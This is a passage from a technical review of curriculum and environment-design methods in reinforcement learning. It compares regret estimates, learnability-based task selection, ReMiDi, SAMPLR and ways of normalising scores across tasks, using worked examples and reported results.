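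Even when an agent's predictions are accurate, its MaxMC, PVL and MNA scores for the coin toss are too high, because they count bad luck as a missed opportunity or good luck as something to learn from. An agent that correctly predicts 0.5 gets a MaxMC score of 0.5, and its PVL and MNA scores both average 0.25.

### Adding the error in predicting the next state

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRACED* that PVL leaves out part of regret. They split the regret of a single action into three parts: the error in the estimated best value of the current state, the reward lost by not taking the best action, and the difference in what can be earned afterwards. PVL corresponds only to the first. The third also depends on whether the agent's model of the environment correctly predicts where each action leads.

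They therefore train a network to predict the next state and add its average error to the score:

estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

Cho and colleagues prove that if similar states have similar values, a wrong model can distort the expected future value by at most a constant times the model's prediction error. This bound doesn't estimate the actual distortion, and the prediction error can be large where there is no regret. In the coin-toss task, the added term stays high however long the agent trains, because no model can predict a fair coin. They acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy when transitions are highly random.

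With the added term, though, an unsolved maze can score above zero if its layout differs from what the model predicted. An impossible maze can too, because the formula doesn't check whether the exit is reachable.

TRACED uses this score within ACCEL, along with *co-learnability*, a measure of how much the estimated regret of other tasks falls after the agent trains on a given task. On 12 test mazes, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 49% of attempts, and agents trained with TRACED succeeded in 70%.

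It is less clear which part matters more. When the researchers removed one part at a time, the success rate was 65% with only the prediction error and 40% with only co-learnability. In separate runs they set the weight of one part to zero, which should be equivalent, but the order reversed, with 50% for the prediction error and 60% for co-learnability. The evidence for the combination is therefore better than the evidence for either part. Surprising tasks are also not necessarily useful, since the success rate fell to 7% when the researchers multiplied the weight on the prediction error by 100.

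### The test on 2,500 navigation tasks

For several years, researchers mostly assumed these estimates were close enough to regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested that assumption in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses obstacles with a laser range finder that reaches 6 metres and can't see round corners.

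They ran the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC on random maps and selected 2,500 of those maps, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on the selected maps again and compared each map's scores with how often the agent succeeded on it.

MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, when it should have fallen. PVL was weakly related to p(1 − p), but it varied so much that many mastered maps scored as highly as those the agent was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the main cause is poor value prediction, because the robot sees little of its surroundings. The simplified case above produces the same kind of error.

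These correlations are weak and come from a single agent, so on their own they wouldn't prove much. The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence. The researchers measured how often the agent could already solve the stored tasks, averaged over training:

| Method and score | Mean success rate on stored tasks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% |
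| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% |

The replay methods' buffers consisted mostly of mastered tasks. A buffer that ranked tasks by true regret would contain few of these, because their regret is close to zero. In a version of JaxNav with four robots, the replay methods failed to beat domain randomisation, which doesn't select tasks.

### Learnability and Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimate with the *learnability* score mentioned above, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A useful task must give the agent some successes to learn from, which occur with probability p, and leave it room to improve, which is 1 − p. Multiplying the two is one way to derive the formula. The product is 0 for tasks the agent always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

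The variance of the result gives the same formula. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, squaring a result doesn't change it, so the average of the squares is p. Subtracting the square of the average leaves p − p² = p(1 − p). The agent's results are therefore inconsistent on a task with high learnability.

A third derivation uses a very simple learner, in which one number x controls the success rate p through p = 1/(1 + e^−x), a common way to turn a number into a probability. A small change in x changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the success rate responds most when it is 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%. Tzannetos and colleagues, who introduced this definition of learnability, had earlier shown for two simple learning settings that choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

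*Sampling for Learnability* (SFL) puts the formula to use. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random tasks.
2. Let the agent play each of them for 2,000 steps without learning, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the 1,000 tasks with the highest p(1 − p).
4. Train for 50 updates on a mixture of these and new random tasks, then start again.

SFL needs many more attempts than the replay methods because it measures p directly instead of relying on the agent's predictions. On fast simulators that run thousands of tasks in parallel, the extra attempts add little time. One SFL run on single-robot JaxNav took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. With a slow simulator or a physical robot, the extra attempts could take longer than the training.

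The tasks SFL selected had a mean success rate of 59% and a mean learnability of 0.22. Tasks in the replay buffers had a mean learnability of only 0.01 or 0.02.

The researchers tested the trained agents on 10,000 random maps that they knew to be solvable and found the maps on which each agent did worst. They then ran each agent on its worst maps again, so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't distort the result. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set, but SFL did much better on the worst maps. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and SFL again did better on the worst random maps.

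The researchers also built an oracle that scored tasks by 1 − p and drew only from solvable ones. When success is worth 1 point and every task is solvable, 1 − p is the true regret, apart from any bonus for speed. In single-robot JaxNav, the oracle was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst maps and the hand-designed ones. True regret was therefore a good guide to useful tasks in that setting, and the regret-based methods fell short because they estimated it poorly.

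The oracle's success depended largely on knowing which tasks were solvable. When impossible maps were included, the same score did poorly, because an impossible map has a success rate of 0 and so gets the top score of 1.

Learnability isn't an estimate of regret. It gives the same score, 0.09, to a task solved 10% of the time and one solved 90% of the time, although their regrets are 0.9 and 0.1. SFL therefore has no minimax regret guarantee, though the replay methods had one only when regret was computed exactly. Learnability also gives its highest score to the coin toss. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other rewards they suggest the variance of the return over repeated attempts, which would also give high scores to tasks whose outcomes depend on luck.

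Cho and colleagues later reported that TRACED, which doesn't measure success rates, did about as well as SFL in the four-robot version of JaxNav. They ran each method only three times, with about a fifth of the original training.

### Keys, doors and boxes

Learnability did worse when success depended on a skill that most random tasks don't require. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* compares the scores on the ordinary mazes, key-and-door mazes and Sokoban puzzles described above. The table gives mean success rates on hand-designed tests.

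| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

Few random mazes require the key, and at first the agent rarely solves those that do. Suppose it solves such a maze 10% of the time and a maze with an open route 50% of the time. Learnability is higher for the open maze (0.25 to 0.09), while MNA is higher for the key maze (0.54 to 0.3 in the simplified case above). The researchers offer a related explanation, that learnability depends only on how an attempt ended.

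PLR with PVL did far worse here than random selection. This is consistent with PVL overrating mastered tasks, since agents first master the mazes where they can ignore the key.

The ranking changes in Sokoban. A single unreachable box or storage place makes a puzzle impossible, so most random puzzles are impossible, and many of the rest are probably very hard. Agents trained with SFL hardly learned anything. With ACCEL, replacing MaxMC with MNA cut the success rate from 51% to 21%. The researchers suggest that MaxMC may work better when a large share of the solvable tasks are already hard. A score that favors the hardest of them could then leave the agent with little it can learn from. So none of these scores is best for every kind of task.

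### Telling unsolved tasks from impossible ones

When a task ends in either success or failure, the benchmark is 1 if success is possible and 0 if it isn't, so estimating the benchmark means deciding whether the task can be solved.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for controllers that must keep a system safe. In its driving example, the weather and the car's initial speed vary, and the controller has to avoid a crash. Some combinations of ice and speed make a crash unavoidable, so training for the worst case fails for the same reason it did with the sealed mazes above.

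A designer could leave out the impossible conditions, but would first have to know which ones they are. If the system involves no randomness, one success under a given condition proves that the task is possible there, but a failure may just mean that the controller isn't good enough yet.

So and colleagues use this asymmetry to train a classifier to predict whether staying safe is possible under a given condition. Some of its training examples are conditions under which a controller has stayed safe at least once, which are always labelled possible. The others come from the current controller's attempts and are labelled by how they turned out. Suppose a controller once handled a patch of ice but now crashes there every time, and this condition is equally common in both sources. If 90% of the examples come from past successes, an ideal classifier gives the ice a 90% chance of being possible.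 It gives a 0% chance to any condition under which no controller can stay safe.

This prevents the method from dropping a task just because the agent has forgotten how to solve it. But it doesn't solve the problem of the maze at the start of this section. A possible task that the agent has never solved has only failures on record, just like an impossible task. A classifier might rate it as possible because it resembles tasks the agent has solved, but that would be a guess.

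The method therefore continues to use some of its training on conditions that no controller has yet handled, and it also practices conditions that the current controller has started to fail. In simulated control tasks, its controllers stayed safe in over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best earlier method's controllers did.

An exact regret score would need no such classifier, because an impossible task has no regret. But a designer who has to estimate regret must still decide whether an unsolved task is impossible. MNA treats every unsolved task as impossible. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time and makes ten attempts, it has about a 60% chance of failing all of them, and MNA would then give the task a score of zero.

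### Scoring the change in the agent

PACE avoids the question of what was achievable and scores a task by how far a trial update moves the agent's parameters:

score = ‖new parameters − old parameters‖² / step size

For the simple learner with one parameter x, the slope of the success rate is p(1 − p). The update moves x by the step size times this slope, so the score is the step size times [p(1 − p)]². In this idealised case, PACE ranks tasks in the same order as learnability does, but without measuring p.

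In practice, each update is computed from a limited number of attempts, which adds noise. On average, the squared length of a noisy update equals the squared length of the true one plus the variance of the noise. The coin toss has a true update of zero, since no action helps, but a few lucky wins can still move the parameters and give it a positive score. A maze that the agent never solves tends to score too low. If every attempt earns nothing and the agent expects nothing, the update will be small and the score will be close to zero.

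Yuan and colleagues also tested PACE in Craftax, a survival game with many floors, enemies and long-term objectives. After a billion training steps, the average score over the middle half of the results was 0.694 for PACE and 0.618 for robust PLR, the strongest alternative. Their confidence intervals, 0.53 to 0.85 and 0.36 to 0.83, overlap heavily. In mazes of 51 × 51 cells, much larger than those used in training, PACE's agents succeeded in 72% of attempts and clearly beat the alternatives. These experiments compared PACE with domain randomisation, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, but not with SFL or any method that used MNA, so it isn't known whether measuring parameter changes works better than measuring success rates.

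### Which errors mislead the choice of tasks most?

In the navigation experiments, the most damaging error was overrating tasks that the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues tried a version of SFL that gave the same score to every task the agent solved only some of the time, and zero to all others. It did worse than standard SFL but still beat the replay methods, both in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules also vary between tasks. Excluding the tasks that the agent always solved or always failed was therefore enough to beat those methods, even without ranking the rest.

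Another experiment, in JaxNav, varied the success rate at which the learnability curve peaks. A peak at 60% worked best, and performance declined slightly as the peak moved higher, but a peak at 99% did badly. A designer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of regret, but does need one that falls to zero once the agent has mastered a task. MaxMC and PVL often fail to do so.

Underrating unsolved tasks matters more when success requires a rare skill, as with the key and door. MaxMC, PVL, MNA and learnability all give little or no credit to tasks the agent has never solved, so a better formula of the same kind won't identify them. Creating easier versions of these tasks may help. With MaxMC as the score, ACCEL reached 72% on the key mazes and 51% on Sokoban, compared with 29% and 36% for PLR. ACCEL's edited tasks differ only slightly from ones the agent has already played, so the agent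 is more likely to succeed on them at least once, and after that the score can be informative.

These experiments provide the least evidence about overrating luck, because most of them used tasks with little or no randomness. When outcomes are random, a single success no longer proves that the agent could have done better. A designer would have to find out whether a different policy would have succeeded more often, which more attempts by the same agent can't show.

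## What happens when no single policy can do its best on every task?

Some tasks leave an agent with regret however well it learns. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes, where the agent walks to a junction and must turn left or right to reach a goal. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, but the agent can't see the goal, so the two mazes look the same to it. The correct turn earns 1 point, the wrong turn loses 1 point, and either one ends the attempt.

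Ignoring discounting, an agent that turns left with probability q has an expected return of 2q − 1 in the left-hand maze and 1 − 2q in the right-hand maze. The best achievable return is 1 in both, so its regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. These add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. Guessing with even odds gives a regret of 1 in each maze, while always turning left gives 0 in the left-hand maze and 2 in the other. More training can't bring the larger regret below 1, because the agent observes nothing before the junction that indicates where the goal is.

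### How learning stalls

Suppose the task generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 points and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, even if the agent never reaches the goal. Once the agent guesses evenly in the T-mazes, its regret there averages 1, so a generator that maximises regret builds no ordinary mazes and splits its tasks evenly between the two kinds of T-maze.

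The agent's largest regret is then 1, the lowest any policy can achieve, so it satisfies minimax regret even if it can't solve a single ordinary maze. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and solves all the others would be better, but minimax regret ranks the two as equal because both have a largest regret of 1. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*. It arises when the agent could still improve on some tasks and can tell them apart from the ones where it can't.

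Learning can also stall later in training. If a right turn in the T-mazes earned only 0.4 points and a wrong one lost 0.4, guessing would have a regret of 0.4. The generator would keep building ordinary mazes until the agent's regret on them fell to 0.4, so an agent that earned 0.5 in an ordinary maze where 0.9 was possible would get no further practice on them.

By the identity from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* given earlier, average regret is the sum of a reducible part, which a better policy could recover, and an irreducible part. For an agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze, each worth 0.9 points, the split is:

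| What the generator builds | Average regret | Reducible part | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only T-mazes, half of each kind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half T-mazes, half ordinary mazes | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Only ordinary mazes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The generator's reward is the total, so it chooses the first row, where the agent has nothing left to learn.

The same paper calculates how much this weakens the guarantee for tasks the agent meets after training. The agent's average return on those tasks can fall short of the best single policy's by as much as the *irreducible regret gap*, which is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the irreducible regret of the new tasks. If the agent meets only ordinary mazes after training, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. No policy can earn more than 0.9 in those mazes, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 rules nothing out.

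### Fixing the worst tasks first

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, which works in stages:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. In the example, the generator settles on the T-mazes and the agent on guessing.
2. Freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the tasks the generator used. A situation here means everything the agent has observed and done so far in the attempt.
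3. Remove those tasks from the generator's options and solve the game again. The agent may change its behaviour only in situations that are not frozen.
4. Repeat until the generator has used every task.

The final policy still has the smallest possible maximum regret. On tasks from earlier stages, the agent meets only frozen situations, so its regret doesn't change. On the remaining tasks, its largest regret can't rise from one stage to the next, because the agent could always keep its previous policy. But the rule doesn't guarantee the lowest possible regret there. If one of the remaining tasks starts out looking like a T-maze, the agent must still guess at the junction, even if another choice would suit that task better.

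The "Bayesian" in the name refers to a further result. In every situation that can occur, the agent acts as if it had assigned probabilities to the tasks it might be in, updated them correctly on what it has seen, and chosen the best action given those probabilities. The probabilities come from the generator's mix of tasks, which may differ from how often the tasks occur in reality.

Applying minimax regret afresh in each situation, measuring regret only from that point on, can increase an agent's largest regret over the whole game. Beukman and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent is in task A or task B, sees a signal that matches its task 99% of the time, and then bets $100 on which task it is in. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average in either task, $2 short of the best. Suppose it instead recalculates after seeing the signal. If the signal is for A, task B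 is still possible, and minimax regret doesn't depend on how unlikely B has become. A wrong bet has a regret of $200 in either task, so the agent tosses a coin, and its largest regret over the whole game rises from $2 to $100. The staged rule avoids this because it never revises behaviour in situations that arose in an earlier stage.

### ReMiDi and its tests

The *ReMiDi* (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) algorithm follows these stages approximately. It runs robust PLR, the replay method described above, for a fixed number of rounds, then starts a new buffer. Before a task can enter the new buffer, the algorithm repeats the agent's actions on the tasks in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects the task if the observations match those from a stored task for the whole attempt. If they match only at the beginning, the agent trains on the part that differs.

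The theory requires as many stages as it takes to cover every task, but the experiments used four for the mazes and two for the lever game and the robots. They also used a single network for all stages, so later training can alter behaviour that should be frozen, and the guarantee holds only approximately.

Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They started with six one-step tasks and two actions. When each task had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret training reduced regret to zero on all six. When the tasks shared observations in pairs, the generator soon chose only the pair with the highest stakes, and the agent's regret on the other pairs stayed higher than necessary. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable regret on every pair.

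In the next game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, one of which is correct. In half of the randomly generated tasks, the agent can see which one, and a pull wins or loses 1 point. In the other half, the answer is hidden and a pull wins or loses 10 points. Random guessing loses about 9.7 points on average when the answer is hidden, so its regret is about 19.7. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible, so robust PLR trained almost entirely on tasks with hidden answers. Both methods found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, the best that guessing allows. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR failed, although both policies satisfy minimax regret.

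The maze experiments gave similar results. When half of the random tasks were T-mazes, robust PLR trained almost exclusively on those and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another version, the agent's observations were all zeros in half of the mazes. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on those mazes and did worse than ReMiDi, but it still solved many of the test mazes. An agent can therefore learn something useful for other tasks by practicing on tasks with irreducible regret.

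The last test used four simulated robots. In some tasks the robot had to walk while the environment distorted its movements. In others it had to guess which of two actions was correct, for a reward of plus or minus 10,000. These are the average returns for undisturbed walking after training:

| Training method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
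| Selecting tasks with the lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Walking earns a few hundred points at most here, so the 10,000-point guess dominates any comparison of regrets.

These experiments show that learning can stall, but Beukman and colleagues chose both the stakes and the share of tasks with irreducible regret. They acknowledge that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every task. Another is that earlier methods estimated regret too poorly to reliably pick the tasks where it was highest. The researchers used exact regret wherever they could calculate it, and they expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

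Switching to learnability, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* does, wouldn't reliably solve this problem. A guess in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze always gets the top score, like the coin toss above. The hidden-lever task scores only about 0.015 because a lucky guess is so rare. A cruder safeguard is to drop a task after a set number of tries, as *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* does in the first phase of its method. That would remove the T-mazes, but it could also remove tasks the agent would have learned with more practice.

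### A benchmark with only the agent's information

A designer could instead compare the agent with the best policy that has only the agent's own information. If left-hand and right-hand T-mazes are equally common, no such policy averages more than 0, so guessing at random has no regret. This benchmark depends on how common each task is. If the goal is on the left 90% of the time, always turning left averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, and guessing at random has a regret of 0.8.

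The designer can't leave these odds to the generator. If the generator builds only left-hand T-mazes, turning left is always correct, so the benchmark rises to 1 and an agent that guesses is again 1 point short. In general, when the generator controls the odds, the largest regret is the same under this benchmark as under the usual one. This is because the best single policy for a mix of tasks can't earn more than the average of the tasks' separate benchmarks, and it earns exactly that when the mix contains only one task.

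The designer has to know the odds to fix them, and fixing them makes the benchmark harder to calculate. In a maze, a route-finding program with a map can calculate the usual benchmark. With fixed odds, the benchmark comes from the best policy for an agent that sees only nearby squares. That policy has to explore, and finding it may be as hard as training the agent. Fixing the odds of every task also turns the rule back into maximising average return, which removes the extra protection on rare tasks. A compromise is to fix the odds only for facts the agent can't observe and let the generator choose everything else.

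### When training changes how often things happen

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tests this compromise and calls it *naive grounding*. Its example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. A generator that favors difficult tasks might produce icy roads far more often than they really occur. Since the car can't see the ice in advance, it would learn to drive slowly in good weather too.

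Jiang and colleagues show that, as long as training includes every task that can occur, changing how often each task appears affects the best policy only if the agent can't work out the relevant facts from what it has observed. If the agent can see the goal, it doesn't matter how often the goal was on the left during training, but if it can't, it learns to rely on the training frequencies. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), a study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, notes that a minimax regret policy is the best response to the generator's worst-case mix of tasks. In the T-mazes that mix is half and half, so the agent guesses, even if the goal is really on the left 90% of the time.

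In one experiment, an agent crossed up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then ate either an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct 70% of the time and the banana 30%, and they earned 3 and 10 points respectively when correct. Always eating the banana was the best policy, averaging 3 points against 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR did worst, because the tasks it chose kept switching the correct fruit. Domain randomisation used the right odds but struggled to learn the long routes, and its average return levelled off at about 1 point. Naive grounding, which fixed the odds of the fruit and let robust PLR choose the rooms, produced an agent that solved more complex layouts.

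Naive grounding has a drawback on icy roads. If ice is rare in reality, it is also rare in training, so the car gets little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed *SAMPLR*, which lets the generator choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an action on the road that the generator built.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, then draws the unseen ice again, using the real odds given what the car has encountered so far.
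3. The agent learns from the result of its action in the second simulator.

The car therefore gets practice in rare situations, such as recovering from a skid, without learning to expect ice everywhere. In the experiment, ice covered about 6% of a track on average, but some tracks had much more. If six of the first ten sections of a track were icy, the estimated chance of ice on the next section would rise from about 6% to 27%. At equilibrium, the policy is close to the best for the real odds, even in situations that come up only on rare tasks.

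The researchers trained the agents on short tracks and tested them on longer ones modelled on Formula 1 circuits. These are the average returns:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of sections | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of sections | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of sections | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

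SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding under realistic conditions and better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR did worst everywhere because it chose tracks with too little ice, the opposite of what went wrong in the self-driving example. It probably did so because cars can get more reward on dry tracks, so regret can be higher there. It can therefore be hard to predict which way a regret-based generator will shift the frequencies.

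SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to any given state, and the designer must know or estimate the real odds. SAMPLR also assumes that training covers every task that can occur. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the generator builds only T-mazes, so SAMPLR doesn't solve the stalling problem. ReMiDi doesn't correct the odds within a group of tasks that look alike.

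### Does training reach the equilibrium?

ReMiDi's guarantee, like those of PAIRED and robust PLR, holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. In the T-mazes, training could instead cycle. The agent learns to turn left, the generator moves the goal to the right, the agent learns to turn right, and so on. The agent may turn left half the time over the whole of training, but at any given moment it always turns the same way and has a regret of 2 in one of the mazes.

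*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a simplified version of the game. The generator only adjusts the probabilities of tasks on a fixed, finite list, and no probability can fall below a set minimum. It also receives an entropy bonus for spreading its choices, which gives it a single best response to any policy. The generator learns much faster than the agent, so it stays close to that best response while the agent slowly improves.

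Under these conditions, training finds a policy that is nearly *stationary*, meaning that small changes to the network would barely improve its result against the generator's best response. The number of training steps needed to reach a tolerance ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can require 16 times as many. A stationary policy isn't necessarily a minimax regret policy, because a very different network might do much better. The theorem also guarantees only that a nearly stationary policy appears at some point during training, so the final policy may not be nearly stationary.

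The entropy bonus also makes stalling less abrupt. Without the minimum probability, the generator's best response gives each task a weight proportional to e^(regret/α), where α is the strength of the bonus. With α = 0.1, a T-maze with a regret of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9. Once regret in the ordinary maze has fallen to 0.5, the T-maze gets about 150 times the weight. A larger α would keep more ordinary mazes in training, but regret would then have less influence on which tasks the generator chooses. Beukman and colleagues likewise expect a stronger bonus to help, but they argue that the generator would still choose tasks from which the agent learns nothing.

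The version Monette and colleagues tested doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. For example, it replaces low-scoring tasks with new ones during training. In mazes where they could calculate exact regret, it did much better than the other methods on the hardest solvable tasks. In XLand-Minigrid, it beat earlier methods only when it scored tasks by learnability, a score the convergence proof doesn't cover.

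Monette and colleagues leave open whether the final policy can also come with a guarantee. Researchers have made more progress for *matrix games*, where each player picks from a short list of actions and a table gives the payoffs. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that even in these games, standard learning methods generally produce policies that don't approach an equilibrium, although the average of those policies does. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a method whose current strategy does approach one, at close to the fastest possible rate, if each player can see the other's actions. The problem is much harder for an agent with a neural network and a huge set of possible mazes.

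## Can dividing by the best achievable score make tasks and users comparable?

A point of regret can mean very different things in different tasks. In the robot experiments of Beukman and colleagues, a single high-stakes guess outweighed everything a robot could earn by walking. A designer could divide each return by the best achievable return in that task, so that the top score is always 1. This removes the effect of the units but doesn't show that the tasks matter equally.

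### Difference, ratio and range

Write V\* for the best achievable return in a task, V for the agent's return, and Vmin for a low reference point, such as the worst possible return or the return from random play. Three common scores are:

- the difference, V\* − V, which is the regret
- the ratio, V / V\*
- the range score, (V − Vmin) / (V\* − Vmin)

Suppose an agent earns 90 in task X, where the optimum is 100, and 0 in task Y, where the optimum is 1. The agent did worse in X if we measure the difference from the optimum, which is 10 points in X and 1 point in Y. It did worse in Y if we measure the ratio to the optimum, which is 0.9 in X and 0 in Y. The range score also depends on the low reference point. If that point is the worst possible return, and this is 80 in X and −1 in Y, the agent scores 0.5 in both tasks.

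The following table shows how the scores change when the rewards or the benchmark change. Each cell gives the score for X, then Y.

| Change | Difference (lower is better) | Ratio | Range score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 0.9, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Multiply all rewards in Y by 100 | 10, 100 | 0.9, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Add 100 to every return in Y | 10, 1 | 0.9, 0.99 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Overestimate both optima by 10 | 20, 11 | 0.82, 0 | 0.33, 0.08 |

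Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes only the difference, and adding a fixed amount to the return of each attempt changes only the ratio. Neither changes the range score. The same isn't true of adding a bonus at every time step, because the agent could collect more of it by taking longer.

Overestimating V\* by e points adds e to the difference, whatever the agent earned. It multiplies the ratio by V\*/(V\* + e) and the range score by (V\* − Vmin)/(V\* − Vmin + e), so the effect depends on the error's size relative to the optimum for the ratio and to the range for the range score. For X, with an optimum of 100 and a range of 20, an overestimate of 10 points cuts the ratio by about a tenth and the range score by a third. An underestimate can push the ratio and the range score above 1.

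The ratio fails when the optimum is zero or negative. If the best achievable return is −10 and the agent gets −20, its ratio is 2, and a worse agent would score even higher. For costs, designers can instead divide the best cost by the agent's. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on business planning problems, does this and also converts every result to a positive scale before dividing. The choice of conversion affects the score. If an investment plan returns 2% and the expert's plan returns 4%, the ratio is 0.5. Adding 1 to both, to get growth factors of 1.02 and 1.04, raises the ratio to 0.98.

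For optima near zero, *Teaching LLMs to Think Mathematically* (2025) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The result can still be meaningless. If the optimum is 0 and the constant is one millionth, a solution that is off by 0.001 has a relative gap of 1,000.

Reinforcement learning researchers often use the range score with random play as the low reference point. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −289 and an optimal return of 10,574 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, so random play scores 0 and a policy with a return of 0 would score about 0.03. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also raises negative scores to 0, so a policy that does worse than random gets the same score as a random one.

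### How dividing changes the choice of policy

Within one task with a positive optimum, all three scores rank policies in the same order. They can disagree once a designer combines several tasks. Suppose policy A earns 90 in X and 0 in Y, while policy B earns 80 and 1:

| Policy | Average return | Average ratio | Largest regret | Largest shortfall as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
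| A | **45** | 0.45 | **10** | 100% |
| B | 40.5 | **0.9** | 20 | **20%** |

Subtracting the optimum doesn't affect which policy has the best average, as shown earlier, but dividing by it can, because it weights each task by 1/V\*. A point in Y then counts as much as 100 points in X. With the range scores above, A and B tie on average, and A's worst shortfall is smaller. The designer's choice of low reference point can therefore decide which policy wins.

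Dividing also makes minimax regret and maximin equivalent, because the two rules agree whenever the best achievable score is the same in every task, and after dividing it is always 1.

The range score can bring back maximin's trouble with impossible tasks. In a maze with the goal sealed off, the best and worst returns are both 0, so the score is 0/0. If the designer records this as 0, all policies tie again. Recording it as 1, because the agent missed nothing, avoids the tie. Tasks that are almost impossible, or almost impossible to fail, are harder to handle. If random play earns 0.50 and the best policy earns 0.51, a lucky extra 0.01 raises the range score from 0 to 1.

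### Where a limited agent puts its effort

If one network could perform perfectly in every task, the weight given to each task wouldn't matter. A network with limited capacity has to give up some performance in one task to improve in another, so changing the task weights changes what it learns.

In a simple model, an agent's return in a task is the optimum times the square root of the share of its capacity it uses there. To maximise its total return in X and Y, the agent should give Y only 0.01% of its capacity. If the designer divides each return by its optimum, the best split is half and half. If the designer also mistakes Y's optimum for 2 instead of 1, points in Y count half as much as they should, so Y's share falls to 20% and the agent's return in Y drops from 0.71 to 0.45. If the designer subtracted the optimum instead of dividing by it, the same error would not change the best split.

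*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a single network trained on 57 Atari games. The size of each learning step was proportional to the returns, so games with large or frequent rewards dominated training. A common fix is to cap each reward, but if no reward is negative, this teaches the agent to collect rewards often and ignore their size.

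Their method instead subtracts a running average of each game's returns and divides by their standard deviation, which doesn't require the best achievable score. They reported results as range scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. With the original rewards, the median score across the games was 0.3% without the method and 107% with it. With capped rewards, it was 60% without and 111% with. Rescaling can make a very large difference, but these experiments don't show whether dividing by the optimum would have worked as well.

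*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) divided agents' scores by an estimated optimum. Its agents played many different games in XLand, a simulated 3D world, and the best achievable score could be far larger in one game than in another. The researchers estimated the optimum for each game from the best mixture of agents they had trained so far, and raised the estimate when better agents appeared. If the estimate rose from 8 to 12, the normalised score of an agent that kept earning 6 points would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 with no change in its behaviour.

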